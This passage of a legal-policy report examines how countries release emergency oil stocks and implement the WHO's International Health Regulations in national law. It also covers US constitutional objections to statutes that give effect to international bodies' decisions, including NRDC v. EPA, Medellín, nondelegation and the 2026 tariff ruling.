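| Germany | EBV | Fuel suppliers, through a levy; EBV borrows to buy oil | Economics minister |
| France | SAGESS and fuel suppliers | Fuel suppliers, partly through charges to the CPSSP; SAGESS borrows to buy oil | Energy minister |
| Netherlands | COVA and oil companies | Fuel buyers, through a levy that funds COVA; companies pay for their own stocks | Energy minister |
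| Ireland | NORA | Fuel buyers, through a levy | Energy minister |
| United Kingdom | Refiners and importers | The companies, which can try to recover the cost in their prices | Energy secretary |

In all five countries a minister decides on the release, even where the oil industry helps run the stockholding body. For example, six of the nine members of EBV's supervisory board come from the industry, but EBV cannot start an emergency release on its own.

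### From an IEA decision to available oil

After a Governing Board decision, a German release goes through these steps:

1. The economics ministry writes a regulation under section 12 of the stock law. The Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, does not vote on it. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must consent only if the release will last more than six months.
2. The minister signs the regulation, and the government publishes it in the Federal Law Gazette.
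3. EBV sends each member a letter stating its share of the oil, which depends on its contributions to EBV's costs, as the Erdölbevorratungsverband's *Release* explains.
4. Members buy the oil at market prices or transfer their share to another member. EBV can offer what is left to the members again or put it out to tender.
5. The ministry informs the Commission and the IEA of the release without delay. It must repeal the regulation as soon as the reasons for it disappear, and it can set a date for refilling the stocks.

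The legal steps can take only a few days. In 2022 the Board decided on a release on 1 March, and the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz issued its *Fünfte Verordnung über die Freigabe von Vorräten des Erdölbevorratungsverbandes* (2022) on 4 March.

The next such regulation, the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie's *Sechste Verordnung über die Freigabe von Vorräten des Erdölbevorratungsverbandes* (2026), has three short sections. The minister signed it on 17 March 2026, and it took effect two days later. It allowed EBV to hold 400,000 tonnes less crude oil, 150,000 tonnes less diesel and 50,000 tonnes less jet fuel than the law normally requires. The ministry did not need the Bundesrat's consent because the regulation lasted less than six months, expiring on 31 August.

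The regulation lifts EBV's duty to keep the oil but does not require anyone to buy it, so sales can fall short of the amount offered, as they can with the American reserve. Because of the price rule, the oil goes to companies willing to pay the market price, whoever their customers are. For a more serious shortage, the ministry can issue a regulation letting a federal agency require EBV to supply particular customers if the public would otherwise go without essential goods or services. The March 2026 regulation did not include this power.

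Physical delivery can take much longer than the legal steps. EBV must store its oil so that all its refined products can reach consumers within 90 days and all its crude within 150 days.

Under the United Kingdom's Energy Act 1976, the energy secretary can order individual refiners and importers to hold a minimum level of stocks. To take part in an IEA release, the secretary temporarily lowers the minimum in those existing orders, without a vote in Parliament. The companies can then sell the excess oil at whatever price they can get, but the lower minimum does not by itself compel them to sell.

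### Public stocks or company stocks

Stocks that companies hold under a legal duty may include oil they would have kept anyway. In 1987 Germany raised EBV's obligation from 65 to 80 days and cut the refiners' obligation from 25 to 15. Total stocks grew by more than the legal change implied, because the refiners did not reduce theirs by the full amount. They probably needed some of that oil to keep their plants running, in which case it would have been little use in an emergency. This account comes from EBV, which has an interest in the comparison, but the explanation is plausible.

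A company whose obligation falls can also keep the oil in the hope of a higher price, or sell it and import less. EBV is not allowed to speculate, so it has no such reason to wait. But it sells mainly to oil companies, which can store what they buy or cut their own imports. Public ownership gives the government more control over the first sale than over what happens to the oil afterwards.

Company stocks also have advantages, since the government needs no new public body or debt, and much of the oil is already at refineries and depots that supply customers. The cost is less visible, but someone still has to pay it. Building a terminal for 500,000 cubic metres of oil costs about €50 million, and filling it costs another €200 million, according to S&P Global's *EU oil stocks reform unlikely to revise 90-day storage target* (2026). A large refiner can finance that more easily than a small importer,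 whereas the German levy charges both the same amount per tonne.

Public stocks seem better suited to meeting an international commitment. Germany compels suppliers in ordinary times, by collecting a small levy from each of them. In an emergency, the minister only has to let a public body sell its oil, whereas under section 251 of EPCA the compulsion begins during the crisis.

Germany still has a law for emergencies that its stocks cannot cover. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *EnSiG* (2025), the Energy Security Act, has separate sections on international obligations and on compensation. A company's legal challenge does not suspend a measure under the act, so the government can carry out the measure before the dispute is settled.

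Neither form of ownership ensures that a country has the right fuels. Of EBV's 19.7 million tonnes at the end of 2025, 10.8 million were crude oil and only 1.2 million were jet fuel. In July 2026 the European Commission wrote in a consultation note that the Middle East conflict had exposed "concrete operational failures" in the EU's oil security system, and pointed to the EU's dependence on imported jet fuel. S&P Global, which saw the note, also reported that the Dutch economics ministry saw no clear reason to raise the 90-day requirement. The Commission's *Workshops on the revision of the EU Oil Stocks Directive* (2026) invited experts to discuss changes that month.

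On 2 December 2026 the Commission proposed stronger reserves of diesel and kerosene and more refining during a crisis, according to Europa Press' *Bruselas propone reforzar las reservas de diésel y queroseno* (2026). Gaveas' *Κομισιόν* (2026) reported that the proposals would also provide fuel stocks for defence and give the Commission more powers. Its powers under the existing directive are limited. In October its president, Ursula von der Leyen, confirmed that the EU would release 100 million barrels over four months, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Soaring energy costs push EU to release oil reserves, delay regulations* (2026). The Commission had no stocks of its own to sell, so national governments had to authorise the releases under their own laws.

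## 2005 to 2026: national laws for the International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) depends on national law even more than the European Commission does in an oil shortage. The WHO can declare an international health emergency and advise governments to screen or quarantine travellers, but it has no border officers and its advice does not legally bind travellers. The International Health Regulations (IHR) therefore require each country to have its own laws in place, and reviews since 2016 have found many gaps in these national laws.

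### How the regulations bind a country

The WHO's constitution lets its assembly of member states adopt health regulations that bind every member except those that object by a deadline. An ordinary treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that choose to join it.

The first WHO regulations, in 1951, covered six diseases: plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. According to Phelan and Gostin's *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (2025), only the first three remained by 1981. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, member states replaced the list with rules for any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its cause. This version, the IHR (2005), came into force in June 2007 and had 197 parties by the end of 2025.

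States had 18 months to object to the 2005 text. In 2022 they shortened the period for later amendments to 10 months, and an amendment now takes effect 12 months after the WHO notifies states of it. A government that accepts an amendment but cannot change its laws in time can declare which changes remain and take up to another year to make them.

A country can become bound by the International Health Regulations under international law if its government does not object to them, but this does not give its officials any powers under domestic law. A British port officer, for example, still needs a statute to detain a sick passenger.

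### What national law has to provide

If a doctor in a district hospital sees several patients with a severe, unfamiliar pneumonia, the hospital should report the cases to a regional health office, which should tell the national government. National officials must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. If the outbreak could become an international emergency, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. They do this through the National IHR Focal Point, an office the WHO must be able to reach at any time.

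The IHR impose these deadlines on the state, so national law has to require doctors, laboratories and regional offices to report. It also has to address confidentiality. The IHR let governments disclose personal data where this is essential for managing a health risk, but a hospital with a legal duty to protect patients' records will want a national law that permits the disclosure.

A country can ask travellers at the border where they have been and require a non-invasive medical examination. If a traveller refuses and there is evidence of an imminent risk, the country can compel an examination, vaccination or quarantine, but only "in accordance with its national law".

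Article 43 lets countries take stricter measures than the WHO recommends, provided the measures are based on scientific principles and the available evidence and are no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives. A country whose extra measures delay travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must normally give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and it must review the measures within three months. The WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

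The IHR also require officials to respect travellers' dignity and to provide food, water and appropriate medical treatment to those in quarantine. Countries generally may not charge travellers for quarantine. In February 2021 England began charging a single adult £1,750 for a stay in a quarantine hotel, which is hard to reconcile with that rule. But because of dualism, a traveller could not rely on the IHR alone to recover the money in an English court.

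### What an emergency declaration changes

The WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the affected country and a committee of experts. If it is, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which can include medical examinations, quarantine or refusing entry to certain travellers. The IHR define these recommendations as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

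A WHO declaration of an international emergency does not oblige countries to follow the WHO's recommendations, and it gives national officials new powers only if their own law says so. It therefore has less legal effect than an IEA decision to release oil, which can arguably oblige members to act. The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but governments that ordered people to stay at home that spring had to find the authority in their own laws.

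### Three ways to supply the powers

Section 45B of the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament added in 2008, lets British ministers make regulations "for giving effect to any international agreement or arrangement" on the spread of infection. This includes agreements made after 2008. The section also lets ministers act against dangers from arriving ships and aircraft without waiting for the WHO. In June 2020 the government used it to make most people arriving in England isolate for 14 days.

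Parliament also barred regulations under section 45B from requiring anyone to undergo medical treatment, including vaccination. Even if the WHO recommended that countries require vaccination, as the IHR allow, British ministers would need a new act to force it on travellers.

The United States accepted the IHR with a reservation about federalism. Where an obligation falls within the powers of the American states, the federal government promised only to bring that obligation to the states' notice "with a favorable recommendation". Iran objected that the United States was evading its responsibilities. The EU's member states declared that they did not read the reservation as weakening American obligations, because a country cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking an international commitment. The United States also recorded its understanding that the IHR give private people no rights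 they can enforce in court.

The Public Health Service Act of 1944 gives the federal government its own quarantine powers. The government can make rules to stop disease from entering the country or spreading between states, and can detain people who have certain diseases listed by the President. Under rules the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopted in 2017, officials can detain an interstate traveller who is infected but not yet contagious only if the disease would be likely to cause a "public health emergency". A WHO declaration is one of several ways an outbreak can meet that definition.

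This reference to the WHO's declaration has little effect, though critics have attacked it as a surrender of sovereignty. Officials do not need the declaration, because the CDC's director can also decide that an outbreak meets the definition. The declaration is also not enough to let them detain someone, because the disease must be on the President's list and officials must reasonably believe that the person is infected. American courts have also read the Public Health Service Act of 1944 narrowly. In August 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a CDC ban on evictions, which the agency had justified as a way to slow the spread of COVID-19.

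India relied mainly on two general laws during the pandemic. The Epidemic Diseases Act of 1897 gives broad emergency powers but does not deal with surveillance, laboratories or medical supply chains. The Disaster Management Act of 2005 treats an epidemic as one kind of disaster among many. An article published by the O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, blames this combination for poor coordination between the central and state governments and for slow decisions. Attempts to pass a dedicated law in 2017 and 2020 failed, and in August 2024 an expert group at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, called for one again.

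India could still act very quickly, and in March 2020 the government used the 2005 act to lock down the whole country with about four hours' notice. But the old laws did not cover the routine duties in the IHR, such as who must report an outbreak to whom, and which government is responsible for what. A general emergency law can supply the power to give orders, but it is a poor substitute for rules that officials must follow every day before an emergency begins.

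### What reviews of national laws have found

Since 2016, countries have been able to volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation, a WHO-supported review of how well they can carry out the IHR. The third edition has 56 indicators in 19 areas, including legal instruments, according to *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security*. Countries receive a score from 1 to 5 on each indicator, and a 4 means the country has demonstrated the capacity.

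A country can rise above the lowest legal score without changing any law, because the lower scores measure how well it knows the laws it already has. It must first make an inventory of them, according to the *Checklist and Template Report for IHR (2005) Legal Analysis* from Resolve to Save Lives, a public health organisation. The organisation expects a country to qualify for a score of 2 if it completes the checklist and the relevant national bodies confirm the results.

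*Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* examined 55 countries and found a median score below 4 on 43 of 48 indicators. The indicators cover many subjects besides law, so the scores show that countries were generally unprepared but not how much their laws contributed.

Governments also score their own capacities. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (Xiao, Khut and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score across 15 capacities in the WHO's Western Pacific region rose from 68 percent in 2021 to 72 percent in 2022, then fell to 66 percent in 2023. Nine states' scores moved by at least ten percentage points. Laws and laboratories seldom change that fast, so some of the movement may reflect how officials filled in the forms.

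WHO's *Strengthening national legislation around the International Health Regulations (IHR)* counts guidelines, operating procedures and agreements between ministries as national legislation. Such documents can organise officials' work but cannot authorise anyone to detain a traveller. If evaluators use this definition, a country could score well and still lack the legal power to compel people.

Reviewing individual statutes reveals more than an evaluation score does. Nigeria did poorly on legislation in its 2017 evaluation, and in 2019 its disease control agency began a review of federal law with funding from Resolve to Save Lives. *IHR Implementation In Nigerian Law* (Onyemelukwe, 2025) describes the method. Onyemelukwe first established which subjects the constitution lets the federal government legislate on. She then collected the relevant federal laws and compared them with the IHR,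 using assessment guides from the WHO and Resolve to Save Lives.

Many of the faults she found arose because the laws were old. Nigeria's Quarantine Act was more than 70 years old and followed the WHO's old sanitary regulations, which covered a few named diseases. An outdated list does less harm if someone can add to it quickly, as President Muhammadu Buhari did in March 2020 when he declared COVID-19 a dangerous infectious disease and used the act to lock down Lagos and Abuja.

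Other faults arose because Nigeria created new institutions without revising its older laws. A recent act made the disease control agency the country's focal point, but earlier acts did not clearly recognise this role, which left room for disputes over who was in charge. No federal law governed how local, state and federal authorities should share reports, or how the focal point should communicate with the WHO. Under such laws, the doctor's report about the unfamiliar pneumonia could sit in a regional office for weeks without any official breaking a federal rule. Some newer laws were better. The civil aviation regulations, for example, referred to the IHR by name.

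The Nigerian review is good evidence of what the federal statutes lacked, though it did not cover state laws. It is weaker evidence that those gaps caused harm, because it compared legal texts with a checklist and did not measure whether any gap delayed a response.

### Whether better laws went with a better response

COVID-19 severely affected several countries that had seemed well prepared, which led critics to question whether the evaluations measured anything useful. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* compares countries' scores with their deaths from local epidemics and the pandemic. A WHO review committee concluded that much of the IHR was sound but that countries had not done enough to carry it out.

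Comparisons of this kind are weak evidence about the effects of law. Countries with high scores also tend to be richer, have older populations and count deaths more completely, all of which affect the death rate. Legal instruments are only one of 19 areas in the current evaluation, so even a strong relationship between total scores and deaths would not show that better statutes had saved lives.

New Zealand's experience suggests one reason why the relationship may be weak. In August 2020 its High Court ruled that for nine days earlier that year, the government had told everyone to stay at home without a lawful order requiring it. The court considered the measure justified, but officials had not used their legal powers properly until 3 April. New Zealand still had very few deaths in that outbreak, largely because most people did as the government asked.

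Better laws therefore plausibly improve a country's response, but the evidence is thin. New Zealand's success is also a poor guide to laws that bind companies. A company ordered to give up something valuable has lawyers and a reason to use them, so it is more likely to challenge a defective order during the emergency.

### What the 2024 amendments require

Member states adopted a large set of amendments on 1 June 2024, which came into force for most countries on 19 September 2025. The main institutional change is that each country must have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations, whereas the existing focal points mainly pass information between national bodies and the WHO. One body can do both jobs. Countries must adjust their laws where necessary.

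The new authorities could help with two of the problems that Nigeria found, weak coordination and uncertainty over who may report an outbreak. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* cites an analysis in *BMJ Global Health* that called the authorities potentially transformative for both. But the amendments do not require a country to give its authority power over other ministries. A government could comply by adding the title to an existing health office that still could not instruct the transport ministry or a state government. To avoid this, the article on India proposes placing the authority at the highest level of government, for example in the Prime Minister's Office.

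Some countries needed new legislation even for this change. Croatia told the WHO that it had to amend its infectious diseases law before it could set up an authority. Latvia listed an act and two sets of government regulations that it would have to revise. Croatia and Latvia were among eight countries, including France and South Africa, that asked for an extra year. *The amended international health regulations* (Emami and Aperce, 2025) identifies coordination between sectors and work below the national level as areas where the amendments have implications for domestic law.

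The amendments also create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The Director-General declares it by the same process, and the resulting recommendations are still only advice. Every pandemic emergency is by definition also a public health emergency of international concern, so a national law that refers to the older alert, as the American quarantine rules do, already covers the higher one.

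Other new duties are heavily qualified. Countries must maintain or increase domestic funding for the IHR "as necessary", and must help one another gain access to medicines and vaccines, but both duties are "subject to applicable law and available resources". A government could therefore argue that it does not have to help because its own law does not allow it. The 1974 oil agreement, by contrast, required members to pass whatever laws they needed to carry it out. A new committee of IHR parties will encourage countries to carry out the regulations, but it cannot punish those that don't.

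### Who rejected the amendments

Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments before the deadline of 19 July 2025. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) rejected them because they had not finished their domestic approval procedures. Brazil, for example, supported the amendments but told the WHO that its constitution required Congress to approve them. The United Kingdom completed its review within the 10 months allowed and accepted all the changes, according to a written answer published by the UK Parliament.

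The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* explains that Germany's constitution required an act of parliament to accept the IHR amendments. The European Union had invited its members to accept the amendments without reservations, but five countries, including Germany, initially rejected them. The IHR's opt-out system was meant to avoid the delays of ratification, but it works badly for countries whose parliaments must approve new obligations. The WHO's members made this problem worse in 2022 by shortening the deadline for opting out.

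Germany later withdrew its rejection. A count after that in *Update from the World Health Organization* listed the 2024 amendments as in force for 184 of the 197 parties. Nine others still had the text as amended in 2022. The other four (Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia) had an even older version, because they had rejected the 2022 changes and so kept the longer timetable for later amendments. The Netherlands had also rejected the 2024 amendments, which were due to take effect for each of the other three in September 2026 unless that country objected by March. Canada has since withdrawn its rejection of the 2024 amendments.

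Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States did not say they were rejecting to allow time for parliamentary approval. Argentina mentioned legal, institutional and budgetary implications, Israel referred to "current circumstances", and Italy gave no reason in its letter.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained the American decision in a press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), which said that the amended regulations would let the WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the organisation cannot mandate lockdowns, as Channels TV's *Trump pulls US from world health pandemic reforms* (2025) reported. The regulations define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding and recognise each state's right to make its own health laws, which supports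 his reply. A recommendation could still put political pressure on a government, and a national legislature could choose to give it legal force.

The United States was also leaving the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later, after the notice period Congress had set when the country joined in 1948. Phelan and Gostin distinguish being a member of the WHO from being a party to the IHR. The health department made the same distinction in its press release, warning that the amendments would become binding "regardless of the United States' withdrawal from the WHO" unless the government rejected them.

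The rejection left the earlier version of the IHR in force for the United States, including the duty to notify the WHO of serious outbreaks within 24 hours. A non-member of the WHO that has joined the IHR can withdraw from them on six months' notice, but the IHR have no express rule for a party that leaves the WHO. Federal quarantine powers come from the 1944 act, so they did not depend on WHO membership. The withdrawal did not by itself remove WHO declarations from the CDC's 2017 definition of a public health emergency, which officials could change only by amending the rules.

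## 2006 to 2026: constitutional objections to laws that follow an international body's decisions

The critics who saw the CDC's quarantine rules as a surrender of sovereignty would have a stronger case against a law that gives effect to any future decision of an international body.

The objection to these laws is that they let people outside the constitutional system make domestic law, and that the legislature gives away a power that voters only lent to it. Suppose a statute requires every oil company to carry out the decisions of the Council of the Oil Emergency Agreement, which meets abroad. Voters cannot remove most of the Council's members, and a company that loses money usually cannot sue it, because international organisations generally have immunity. A minister can vote there to enlarge her own domestic powers. The legislators who approved the statute did not know what the Council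 would decide.

The argument is stronger in the United States because of *Chadha*, the 1983 ruling against the legislative veto. If one house of Congress cannot change a person's legal rights without the other house and the President, it is hard to see how a committee of foreign governments could. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the argument, and lower courts have mostly avoided it by reading statutes narrowly.

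### Two decisions that American courts would not enforce

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits countries to phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties agreed in 1997 that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would approve at later meetings. For 2005 they approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States, of which 7,659 could be new production and the rest had to come from stocks. They also said a country should allow new production only if its stocks could not meet the need.

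The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tonnes, although the American stockpile seemed to be at least as large as the year's allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. The Clean Air Act let the EPA grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and the group argued that the parties' decisions therefore limited what the agency could do.

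The group lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), where the D.C. Circuit held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The judges reasoned that Congress would otherwise have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed countries to amend a treaty without the Senate. They preferred a reading that avoided ruling on whether Congress could do that. They called the decisions political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating with each other. As an example, they imagined that the United States had a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and that the three countries later met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. The judges thought nobody would take that agreement to have changed American speed limits.

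The ruling is narrower than this reasoning suggests. The Clean Air Act refers to the protocol in two ways, and the D.C. Circuit objected to neither. The act's definition of the protocol is a moving reference because it includes later "adjustments", which the parties can adopt without ratification. For methyl bromide, Congress used a fixed reference, telling the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. Both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, so the case did not test the moving reference. Judge Harry Edwards, concurring, stressed that the protocol contained only an "agreement to agree" on critical uses, and that the later decisions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting its words.

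*NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, questioned whether an international body's decisions are only political commitments. The doubt is reasonable, since a decision can bind a country internationally even if its own courts will not apply it. The Supreme Court drew that distinction in 2008.

José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The authorities had not told him that a 1963 treaty entitled him to have his consulate notified of his arrest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans, including his. President George W. Bush then declared in a memorandum that state courts would give effect to the judgment. The Texas courts refused because Medellín had raised his treaty claim too late under state rules.

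In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Texas, accepting that a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) created an international obligation but holding that it was not domestic law. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments, which the Supreme Court read as a promise of future action by governments and legislatures. The Charter's only remedy for a breach is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Medellín's lawyers could not name any country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as automatically binding.

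Bush's memorandum did not help Medellín, because a President's power has to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. A treaty that needs legislation cannot authorise the President to act in place of Congress. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, before Congress had passed any law to carry out the judgment.

Congress could have passed a law giving the international ruling domestic effect. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress regularly does this, and cited a statute on investment disputes. In that statute, Congress agreed in advance that American courts would enforce the money awards of certain international tribunals as if they were final judgments of a state court.

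In both cases a private party tried to make an unwilling authority follow an international decision. Neither ruling stops a President from following such a decision when a statute allows it. The D.C. Circuit said expressly that it was not reducing the executive's power to carry out international arrangements within the limits of existing law.

The difference matters for the finding of 1 March 2022, in which President Biden treated an IEA decision as an American obligation and ordered a sale of oil. The IEP Agreement requires members to carry out the Governing Board's decisions, whereas the ozone treaty did not mention the conditions that its parties later attached to critical uses. The objection from the methyl bromide case, that a decision taken at a meeting is only a political commitment, is therefore weaker against the finding. Under *Medellín*, an international obligation can also exist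 without being domestic law. EPCA itself authorizes a sale if such an obligation exists and requires one, so the obligation does not have to be domestic law.

### The UN Participation Act

In section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, Congress gave the President standing power to carry out Security Council sanctions. Whenever the Council calls on the United States to take part in sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the President may, despite any other law, investigate, regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their people "to the extent necessary to apply such measures".

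Section 5 is a moving reference because it covers every sanctions decision the Council makes after 1945. Three features make it easier to defend than the invented oil statute. The President "may" act but does not have to. The section applies only to foreign dealings, so he probably could not use it to shut an American factory that bought and sold only at home. And the Council cannot adopt sanctions over an American veto, although the executive branch, not Congress, decides whether to cast it.

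OpenJurist's *22 U.S.C. § 287C* lists only 15 decisions that applied section 5 of the act, the latest from 2017. The leading one, *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), arose from sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. President Johnson had used section 5 to ban Rhodesian goods, including chrome. In 1971 Congress passed a law that in effect required the executive to let the chrome in again. Charles Diggs, a member of Congress, and others sued to stop the imports. The judges agreed that the new law broke a treaty commitment but held that Congress was entitled to break it. Congress reversed itself in 1977, and section 5 still has a sentence about enforcing the Rhodesian sanctions.

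Presidents often combine section 5 with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). On 5 July 2000 the Security Council called for a ban on rough diamonds from Sierra Leone that lacked official certificates, because rebels were using them to finance a war. President Clinton imposed the ban on 18 January 2001, more than six months later, although section 5 had let him act at once. He cited both laws, according to *Publication of Executive Order 13194* (2001) by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 107-24* records that he told Congress the Council's resolution had "mandated in part" his action.

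### How much power Congress can delegate

A law like section 5 must also satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving its legislative power to anyone else. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on the power it grants.

The court used this doctrine to strike down provisions of federal law in only one year, 1935, and the first of those cases was about oil. Several American states had set production quotas, and a federal statute let the President ban interstate shipments of oil that exceeded them. The statute did not specify when he should do so or require him to make any finding. In 1976 the court considered a law that let the President restrict imports after an official had found a threat to national security. President Ford had used it to charge fees on imported oil, and the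 court held that the law's conditions easily satisfied the doctrine.

The latest test came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate or cap, and the charge rose from under 4 percent of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge with the help of a private company, which forecasts the fund's costs. Challengers argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC and that the FCC had passed some of it on to the company. They also argued that the intelligible principle test was too weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*.

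The challengers lost by six votes to three. The majority held that the statute limited the FCC by requiring it to collect an amount "sufficient" for defined services to defined groups. It also held that the private company's role was lawful, even though the FCC seldom changed the company's forecasts, because they "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

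A government lawyer defending an emergency law could similarly argue that an international body's decision is a recommendation that takes effect only when an American official adopts it. The comparison is imperfect because the FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, while no single government has that kind of control over the IEA's Governing Board.

The separate opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court give a better idea of the limits. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy, where the President has some constitutional powers of his own. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented with two colleagues, mainly because he considered the charge a tax. But he agreed with the majority that a broader power needs clearer limits, and wrote that an agency needs far more detailed instructions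 to regulate an entire industry than to design a tax stamp.

Section 251 of EPCA would very probably survive a nondelegation challenge because it concerns one commodity and one treaty, requires findings and sets time limits. A statute that let the President take "any measure" an international body recommended for an industry would be much closer to the one the Supreme Court rejected in 1935.

### The tariff ruling and major questions

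A statute can satisfy the nondelegation doctrine and still not authorise what a President does under it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not read vague words as granting a power of great economic or political importance, on the reasoning that Congress would have granted such a power clearly.

IEEPA lets the President "regulate" imports after declaring a national emergency about a foreign threat. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country, at one point raising the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. The government collected more than $200 billion in tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

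In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax.

Only three of the six justices in the majority, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine. They rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, quoting an old warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". They also declined to exempt foreign affairs, at least for tariffs. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by two justices, would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine.

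The doctrine therefore did not win a majority in the case, and The Regulatory Review concluded that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. Anyone drafting an emergency law should still plan for it, because the same three justices could decide a closer case.

The ruling left most of IEEPA intact. The U.S. Supreme Court described the powers listed in the act, such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, as ordinary tools for dealing with foreign threats, and cited the Sierra Leone diamond ban as an example. It declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. A President therefore has a much stronger legal basis for using the act to forbid a transaction than for using it to raise money.

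Roberts thought it telling that no President had found a tariff power in IEEPA in nearly fifty years. That reasoning is awkward for standby powers, which are supposed to stay unused, sometimes for that long. No President has ever ordered oil companies to share oil under section 251, for example. That should not hurt the government in court, because section 251 says plainly what the President may order. If the wording were vague, the lack of any earlier use to help explain it would weaken the government's case.

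### Replies to the objection

Supporters of these laws argue that the legislature never loses control, because it can repeal the law or refuse to follow a particular decision. Congress refused to follow one in the Rhodesian chrome episode, and the courts let it. The argument is weaker when the executive wants to keep the power. Roberts complained in the tariff case that Congress could end an emergency only with enough votes to override a veto. In a parliamentary system, the government usually controls the majority that would have to vote for repeal. Putting an expiry date on each order therefore answers the objection better than relying on the legislature's power to repeal.

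It also matters who gives the final order. If a minister must find that the conditions are met, and may decline to act, then the order comes from someone who answers to domestic voters and courts. *Consumers' Research* suggests that American courts do not examine how carefully such an official deliberates before agreeing. Critics can fairly say that this protects the form of national control more than the substance, because a minister who has just voted for a measure in Paris is unlikely to refuse it at home a week later.

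The strongest reply is that the international decision can be a condition for using a power without being the source of it. Compare these two invented clauses:

- "The Minister shall order oil companies to take the measures that the Council decides."
- "If the Council declares an oil emergency, the Minister may order oil companies to sell up to 10 percent of their stocks."

The first clause lets the Council write the rule, while under the second the legislature has already written the rule and the Council's action triggers it, much as an earthquake might.

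The US Supreme Court upheld a law of the second type as early as 1892, although the law's effect depended on what foreign governments did. The law, a tariff act of 1890, let sugar, coffee and some other goods in free of duty, but required the President to suspend the exemption if he found that the exporting country was charging unreasonable duties on American products. Congress had already fixed the rates that would then apply.

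Congress still writes laws whose effect depends on an international body's decisions. A statute of 2000 requires the President to get Congress's approval before he restricts exports of food or medicine to a foreign country for reasons of foreign policy or national security. The statute's definitions exempt restrictions that carry out a mandatory Security Council decision and restrictions under a multilateral regime whose other members have agreed to substantially equivalent measures. The international decision removes the need for Congress's approval, but the President's power to restrict exports comes from other American laws.

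This reply is weaker the more a statute leaves its content for the international body to decide. Section 5 of the UN Participation Act is in between, because Congress chose the subject and the kinds of order, but the Security Council chooses the target and the measures.

### The separate objection from individual rights

A government order that follows an international body's decision may violate a person's rights even if the legislature was entitled to authorize the government to follow that body. Two European cases about Security Council sanctions were decided on this point.

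In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Al-Qaeda. The EU copied the list into a regulation, which froze his assets in every member state. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. A lower EU court dismissed his challenge to the regulation in 2005, reasoning that it had almost no power to question what the Security Council had required.

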